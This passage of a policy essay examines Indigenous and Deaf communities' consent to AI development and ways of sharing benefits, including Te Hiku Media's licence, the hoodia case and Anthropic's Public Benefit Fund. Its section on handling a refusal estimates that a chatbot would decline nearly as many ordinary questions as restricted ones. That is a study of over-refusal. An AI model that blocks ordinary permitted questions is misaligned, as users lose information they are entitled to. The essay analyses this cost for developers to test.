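At UN meetings in 2026, several speakers said consent should cover much more than data collection. Maren Storslett, of the Sámi Parliament of Norway, told the Expert Mechanism's July session that respect for Indigenous rights, including free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), must apply "across the entire life of AI systems", according to a United Nations transcript. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus called on companies to prevent the commercial use of Indigenous knowledge and languages without collective consent. The European Union also supported respect for FPIC in AI. Miole and Park want consent built into design, deployment, evaluation and revision.

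Some of the demands were about land. Storslett said that data centres and related mining already put pressure on Sámi territory. Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) reports that experts at the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, another UN body, urged governments to prevent land-grabbing and water exploitation linked to data centres. Article 32 covers such projects directly. A people may therefore have firmer legal grounds for refusing a data centre on its land than for refusing a sentence about its stories.

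None of these statements binds a developer. UN DESA's *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples’ rights in the age of AI* cites a 2024 General Assembly resolution on human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, but that is not a treaty either. The Asian caucus asked the Expert Mechanism to write specific guidance on AI, and that guidance will have to address the workload of answering consent requests. If five developers each updated their models every month and sought a nation's consent each time, the nation would receive 60 requests a year. It would be more workable to require new consent only when a developer changes a rule about the nation, finds a new use for its material, or fails an agreed test.

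### What a model should do after a refusal

Suppose the nation turns down every invitation, and in July a teacher asks a chatbot for one of the winter stories. If the developer has done nothing, the model may well repeat a version that an outsider published long ago. The refusal then leaves the developer's default in place, which may suit the developer.

The model could decline to speak for the nation. This makes sense for restricted stories, claims about what the nation believes, and requests to write in an elder's voice. It makes much less sense for the nation's location, treaties or elected government, because refusing to discuss these makes the nation harder to learn about. Even under a narrow rule, the model will decline some ordinary questions. If 50 of every 1,000 questions about the nation seek restricted stories, and the model declines 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest,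 it will decline 45 restricted questions and about 48 ordinary ones. The developer would need to test how often the model answers restricted questions and how often it declines ordinary ones.

Alternatively, the model could refer users to the nation's own website or cultural centre. The teacher would then learn that the nation has rules about its stories and where to ask about them. But a small office may not want thousands of enquiries from chatbot users, and some communities publish nothing. The developer should link only to pages meant for the public and stop referring users there if the nation objects.

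Neither default is enough in the Deaf association's case. If the association refuses to take part, parents will still ask the model about cochlear implants, and declining to answer could harm the child. The model should give accurate medical information, say that deaf people disagree about implants, and draw on what Deaf organisations have already published, naming them as the source. The developer would be choosing the words alone, so it should say publicly that no Deaf organisation approved them.

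In each case, the developer should choose a default that gives it no advantage from the refusal and still gives users the information they need. For the stories, that probably means the model declines to tell them, explains why in a sentence, and answers ordinary questions about the nation. The nation should be able to correct an error without joining a consultation, but nobody should expect it to monitor a product it wanted no part in.

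### Refusals that affect other people

One group's refusal can block another's plans. The Oglala Sioux Tribe has supported the Lakota Language Consortium, which works with three schools on the tribe's Pine Ridge reservation. If Standing Rock's ban applied to all use of the Lakota language, it would override the Oglala's choice. A refusal should therefore cover a people's own recordings, name and protocols, but not a whole language or tradition that others share. When two nations tell the same story under different rules, the model could identify whose version it is giving and follow that nation's rule. A nation that thinks its neighbour should not share the story will still object, but a developer lacks the standing to settle that dispute.

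Leaders might also use refusal to silence their own members. The Declaration guarantees its rights equally to men and women, and Article 46 requires a people to respect everyone's human rights when exercising its own rights. The Expert Mechanism asks for representation of women, young people and people with disabilities, but leaves disagreements within a people to that people's own institutions. This is the right rule for outsiders, but it does little to help a member whose complaint is about those institutions.

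A developer can avoid making matters worse by separating personal testimony from shared knowledge. A woman from the nation should be free to tell the developer about her own life, and her leaders' refusal should not stop a chatbot from discussing court records or news reports about them. The developer must not present her account as her nation's consent. If she offers a restricted story, the developer can turn it down without silencing her, because she can publish it elsewhere and has no right to have a company train a model on it.

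A developer may also respond to a refusal by looking for a more agreeable group. If the Deaf association says no, a smaller organisation may welcome the money and attention. That organisation has every right to speak for its own members, but the developer should tell it about the earlier refusal, and any reasons the association was willing to share, before talks begin. The published account should name both organisations, if the association agrees, so that readers do not mistake the second group's consent for the first's.

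## Sharing the benefits

The money that might attract a smaller organisation is usually a fee for its members' time. Even a good fee is different from benefit-sharing, which is an agreed return to a community for what it contributed. That return can be money, ownership, services or capacity, and it can last as long as the developer uses the contribution.

### What a fee covers

Google DeepMind paid participants in its STELA focus groups $75 an hour, according to Bergman and colleagues. That was more than three times the median American hourly wage at the time. Each of the 44 participants received $150, for a total of $6,600, or about $174 for each of the 38 rules the study produced.

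The fee paid participants for two hours of reading and talking, but not for any later use of the rules, and the rest of the communities the rules were meant to protect got nothing. As far as anyone outside DeepMind can tell, the rules never went into a product, so there may have been no profit to share, but participants would have had no claim to any. Bergman and colleagues themselves warn that participatory methods can be extractive when they improve "technologies that primarily benefit the developer".

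Other exercises disclosed less about payment. Of the four urban projects behind the Participation Ledger, only one stated its payment terms. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with public input, but that money went to the organisers. Anthropic thanks people for their time in its account of its talks with religious and cross-cultural groups, but does not mention payment. It may have paid them, or the clergy and scholars may have regarded the talks as part of their work.

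People who accept a fee can also give up more rights than they realise. The Lakota elders' hourly pay, for example, came with releases that the Lakota Language Consortium still relies on. The Deaf association's contract should therefore state which rights the $300 meeting fee does not cover, such as the right to train other products on the transcripts.

### Who gains from a better model

In *Provocation*, Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) argue that marginalised communities pass their expertise to the owners of AI models without gaining continuing control or ownership. Their example is an invented activist, Thuy, who labels photographs of Vietnamese artefacts so that a company's image generator will depict them correctly. The company pays her once, improves the generator and puts it behind a paywall. Thuy's neighbours then have to pay for an improvement that depended on her work, and they can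 use it only if they have a reliable internet connection and can navigate the interface.

Thuy might still gain if other people used the generator to make better pictures of Vietnam. But Dalal and colleagues cite media research showing that better representation does not by itself improve people's material circumstances. Better pictures could even leave Vietnamese people worse off, because a textbook publisher that can generate accurate ones may stop paying them for advice.

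The complaint that participants don't share in the benefits is older than AI. Birhane and colleagues note that American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office technology more cheaply, without necessarily benefiting the people who took part. They also quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate" but ends with "they profit" instead of "they participate".

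Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their case is speculative, and they want developers to be clearer about who will benefit, not to stop asking communities. Parts of their argument apply only weakly to the Deaf association. It wants hearing parents to get good answers from all chatbots, many of which have a free version, so it would benefit if developers widely adopted its sentence.

The warning about lost work applies more strongly here. Some hospitals pay Deaf adults to visit families after a diagnosis. If a chatbot learns to describe signing well, a hospital may decide it no longer needs the visits. The association's members would have helped eliminate their own jobs, and families would lose the chance to meet a Deaf adult.

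### How Te Hiku Media built its own tools

Te Hiku Media is an example of a community keeping its material and building the product itself. It began in 1990 as a Māori radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs collectively to five *iwi*, or tribes. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) recounts how staff interviewed elders on air and recorded important community meetings. In 2013 elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that led the station into digital work. Staff later digitised thousands of hours of audio, found that transcribing it by hand was very slow, and in 2018 won public funding to teach computers Māori.

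A Māori claim over 4G radio frequencies, made under the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, helped fund Te Hiku's speech recognition research, according to *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022). Te Hiku therefore did not need a technology company to pay for its first models.

The staff explained the project to elders first and asked them to read phrases aloud at the station. They also needed younger people and second-language learners, so they then opened the work to the public. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of speech, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA's blog post *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

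Each reader recorded about seven minutes of speech on average. At STELA's hourly rate, paying for the recorded time would have cost $22,500, or $9 per reader. One reader's recordings were worth little alone, but the combined recordings made a speech recogniser possible, and hourly pay cannot reflect that added value. The readers were instead promised that Te Hiku would use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori.

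Several companies soon wanted to commercialise Te Hiku's data, but it turned them down, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service. In Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku explains the refusals by saying that earlier generations had been beaten for speaking Māori and that companies now wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service". Thuy's neighbours have the same grievance, but Te Hiku could act on it because it held the recordings.

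### What the Kaitiakitanga licence requires

*Kaitiakitanga* roughly means guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku looks after the data and the tools made from it but does not claim to own them. Any benefit has to go back to the source of the data and support the station's language work. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that the people who contributed recordings still own them.

Outsiders may use the tools only if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. The licences prohibit surveillance, discrimination and tracking. Te Hiku's programming interface lets other software send audio to its models, but Kukutai (2024) reports that users may not build collections of Māori text or speech with it. Without this ban, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori audio through the transcription tool and train a competing tool on the results.

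Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, a user who submits a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. Many commercial services reserve the right to decide this themselves.

Te Hiku won't release the Māori data openly, even though doing so would help some Māori programmers. It argues that most Indigenous people lack the computers and money to profit from open data, while large companies have both. This is a good argument against unrestricted release, but restricting release gives Te Hiku a great deal of discretion, because it judges whose intentions fit Māori values and can change what it calls a "living" licence. A Māori start-up that it refused might feel much as Ray Taken Alive did when the Lakota consortium controlled his grandmother's recordings. Unlike the consortium, though, Te Hiku has the backing of five tribes,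 and its trustees represent them.

The licence also can't stop a company from training on Māori speech it finds elsewhere. Te Hiku has published an essay calling OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition model that covers Māori, "another case study in Colonisation". No court appears to have enforced the licence, and Te Hiku does not seem to have published its earnings from it. The clearest sign of wider acceptance is that a New Zealand government innovation lab, with Te Hiku's permission, made the licence its default for Māori cultural content, as Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes.

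As of May 2026, Te Hiku's system recognised Māori with 92 per cent accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82 per cent, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). A separate project, led by a university researcher named Keegan, has built a synthetic voice from a speaker named Katipa. Keegan is discussing guardianship of the model with Katipa's three tribes rather than leaving it with the university. A Wellington company donated a year of hosting and computing, after which somebody will have to pay for both.

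Te Hiku faces a similar question. Its current platform, Papa Reo, is meant to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes it as a seven-year government-funded programme. Te Hiku won the funding in 2019, so the money may be close to running out unless the government renews it. The community owns valuable tools, but it would then need another way to pay for their upkeep.

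### Two licences for African languages

Nwulite Obodo is one of two newer licences that try to use control of language data to secure a return for communities, without one organisation having to judge every user's intentions. The Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria wrote the licence, whose Igbo name means roughly "build up the community". Broadly, people in Africa and other developing countries may use and adapt the data if they give credit and share their own versions on the same terms. Users in richer countries must also agree on a return to the community, such as money or training.

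The South African company Lelapa AI and its partners introduced the Esethu licence in 2025 with a collection of recorded isiXhosa speech. It distinguishes mainly between African organisations, which can use the data commercially for free, and outside companies, which must pay to do so. The income is supposed to fund more data collection in African languages.

| | Kaitiakitanga | Nwulite Obodo | Esethu |
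|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets easier terms | People whose purposes fit Māori values, with priority for Indigenous communities | Users in developing countries | African organisations |
| What others owe | Permission, case by case | An agreed return to the community | Payment for commercial use |
| Where benefits go | Back to the data's source and into language work | To the community the data came from | Into further data collection |

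A rule based on location is easier to check than one based on good intentions, but it is also easier to get round. A large company could download the data through a subsidiary in Lagos. The rule would also give a wealthy African firm better terms than a struggling charity in Lisbon. None of the three licences' sponsors appears to have published income figures or reported a successful lawsuit. The two African licences are still young, so the lack of reported income doesn't show that they have failed. But their legal position is uncertain because courts have not settled when a trained model counts as a copy or adaptation of its data.

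The Deaf association could borrow this structure for its test questions and its members' scores. It might let Deaf organisations and public hospitals use them free and charge developers. It could not do the same for the sentence about signed languages, because anyone can adopt its idea without copying a file.

### What happened with hoodia

The San, Indigenous peoples of southern Africa, have long chewed a succulent called hoodia to hold off hunger on hunting trips. In the mid-1990s South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) patented the plant's appetite-suppressing compounds without asking the San. It licensed the patent to a British company, Phytopharm, which brought in Pfizer to develop a weight-loss drug. When journalists asked about the San in 2001, Phytopharm's head said he had thought they had died out.

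After a public outcry, the CSIR and the South African San Council signed an agreement in March 2003. The San would receive 8 per cent of the CSIR's milestone payments as development advanced, and 6 per cent of its royalties once a product was on sale. These shares came from the CSIR's income, not from drug sales, so if the CSIR earned a 1 per cent royalty on sales of $100 million, the San would receive $60,000 of its $1 million.

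Pfizer withdrew in 2003. Unilever took over the following year, then abandoned the project in 2008 because of doubts about the extract's safety and effectiveness. The San's trust received no royalties from the project, only a little over half a million rand (less than $100,000) in milestone payments. Meanwhile, other companies sold hoodia diet pills abroad, and most paid the San nothing.

The San also had to decide who should share the money. They live in several countries, and nobody could say which community had first discovered hoodia's effect. The council that signed the agreement represented only South African San, so San organisations agreed to use a trust to share the benefits with San in Namibia and Botswana. This was fairer than paying only the South African San, but the agreement did not include the Nama, who also used hoodia.

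The association should therefore ask for some money at the start, because it may earn little from a royalty if the product fails. It should also agree on who will share any payment before the money arrives, since Deaf organisations in other countries may have developed the same principle independently.

### Why values are harder to price

A hoodia drug would have had its own sales figures, and a Māori speech recogniser would not exist without Māori speech. But a rule about signed languages is one sentence among thousands in the specification for a product that people mostly buy for other reasons.

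The developer could try to measure the rule's value by giving half its users a model trained without it. Suppose 5 per cent of users normally pay for a subscription, and the rule raises this to 5.1 per cent. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each half is:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

In this formula, p is the usual share of people who pay and d is the difference to detect. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.001, the test needs about 760,000 people in each half. American screening programmes identify about 6,000 infants with hearing loss a year, so there would never be enough parents to test. The developer could include everyone else, but the rule wouldn't change the answers they get.

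Even a large effect may have several causes. Suppose a hospital network will pay $1 million for the app only if it passes both the association's test and a medical accuracy test. The sale falls through if either set of rules is missing, so each seems to be worth the whole $1 million. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint gain by averaging what each contributor adds across every order in which they could join. It would give each side $500,000. But the sale also needs the developer's model. Counting the model as a third contributor reduces each share to $333,333, and counting the hospital's data as a fourth reduces it to $250,000. The formula gives exact shares only after somebody has decided who counts as a contributor.

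Some valuable rules also lose the developer money. A model that declines to tell the First Nation's winter stories may disappoint users, so a royalty on sales would pay the nation nothing for the rule. The royalty would pay more if the nation let the developer sell the stories, which is what the nation wanted to prevent.

Payment can also distort testimony. If delegates earned a bonus for each adopted rule, they would have reason to propose what the developer already wanted. If the association took a share of the app's sales, it might hesitate to pause the app after a failed test. The ledger's participation credits could have the opposite effect, since an association paid for each regression it catches might write tests that almost any new version would fail. A large personal payment for describing a childhood operation might persuade someone short of money to relive it.

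These are reasons to separate payment from what people say, not to pay them less. The developer can pay delegates and testers a flat rate whatever they conclude, and negotiate and settle the community's return before the first meeting. The size of that return might reflect the association's costs, the developer's revenue from the relevant product, and what the developer would have paid consultants for similar work.

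### Which returns would suit the Deaf association

With a pooled fund, the developer would not have to price each rule. It might set aside 1 per cent of its revenue from hospitals for all the communities that helped write its health rules. If that revenue were $20 million, 20 communities would share $200,000, or $10,000 each. That would pay for some meetings but not a member of staff. Equal shares would also reward a community for splitting into two organisations, while shares based on membership would leave small groups with very little. Context reports that Running Wolf, a Native American language technologist, has suggested an Indigenous data cooperative that could compensate communities. A cooperative would at least let contributors decide how to divide the money.

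The association could also own a product and charge for it. Its test of parents' questions is the best candidate, because developers and hospitals would need it again for every release and would struggle to write a credible version themselves. If ten hospital networks each paid $10,000 a year, that would cover one coordinator and some of the scoring. The hospitals should be the customers, since an association that depended on developers' fees might become reluctant to fail their models. Te Hiku's experience suggests that the association would also need money for years when few hospitals bought the test.

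Free access is the cheapest return for a developer to offer and probably the least useful here. Hearing parents would use the app most, rather than the association's members. A text-only chatbot also serves some signers poorly, because written English is their second language. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists discounts for nonprofits among the activities that have commercial value for the company as well as public benefit. A discount can bring in new customers, so the association shouldn't accept one in place of money.

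Training and jobs would meet a more obvious need. The developer could fund interpreter training, as in the partnership described earlier, and employ Deaf people to write and score test questions. The interpreters would still be useful if the developer went out of business. But a job benefits the person who gets it, and a developer that hired the association's two best negotiators would weaken the association. Training is also a poor substitute for control, as the Havasupai found with their free summer courses.

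Ownership of the test and a fixed sum for interpreter training seem the best combination for the association. A share of a pooled fund would also help, but it would be too small and unpredictable to rely on. Another community, such as the First Nation, might want money for its own archive and no product.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund far larger than any of these. It committed 5 per cent of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the IPO price, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese report on the final prospectus. The board may add up to 2 per cent more each time the share price rises by half and stays there long enough.

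Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or distribute money directly to "specific populations". Its main example of such a population is workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Neither Anthropic nor the press coverage, including ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), appears to connect the fund with people who gave input on Claude's constitution or whose writing was used to train the model. Participants in the 2023 public vote and the religious scholars in the later dialogues therefore have no special claim on it.

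There is a case for not tying the fund's payments to helping write the rules. A worker who loses a job to AI may need the money more than someone who once voted on a list of principles, and a fund for the public should not favour people who happened to be invited to a meeting. But without that tie, the fund is philanthropy rather than benefit-sharing. Anthropic's board decides on payments until it approves a governance structure for the fund. Four initial managers will then make the decisions: three of the company's co-founders and the chair of the trust that elects most of its board.

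The fund could do both. One-thousandth of its initial value would be about $70 million, enough to support many associations' tests, archives and training for years. To count as benefit-sharing, this money would need published criteria for contributing communities, and those communities would need to choose some of its managers. Anthropic has said it will describe the fund's governance in the coming months, so communities that have advised the company can still ask for these terms.
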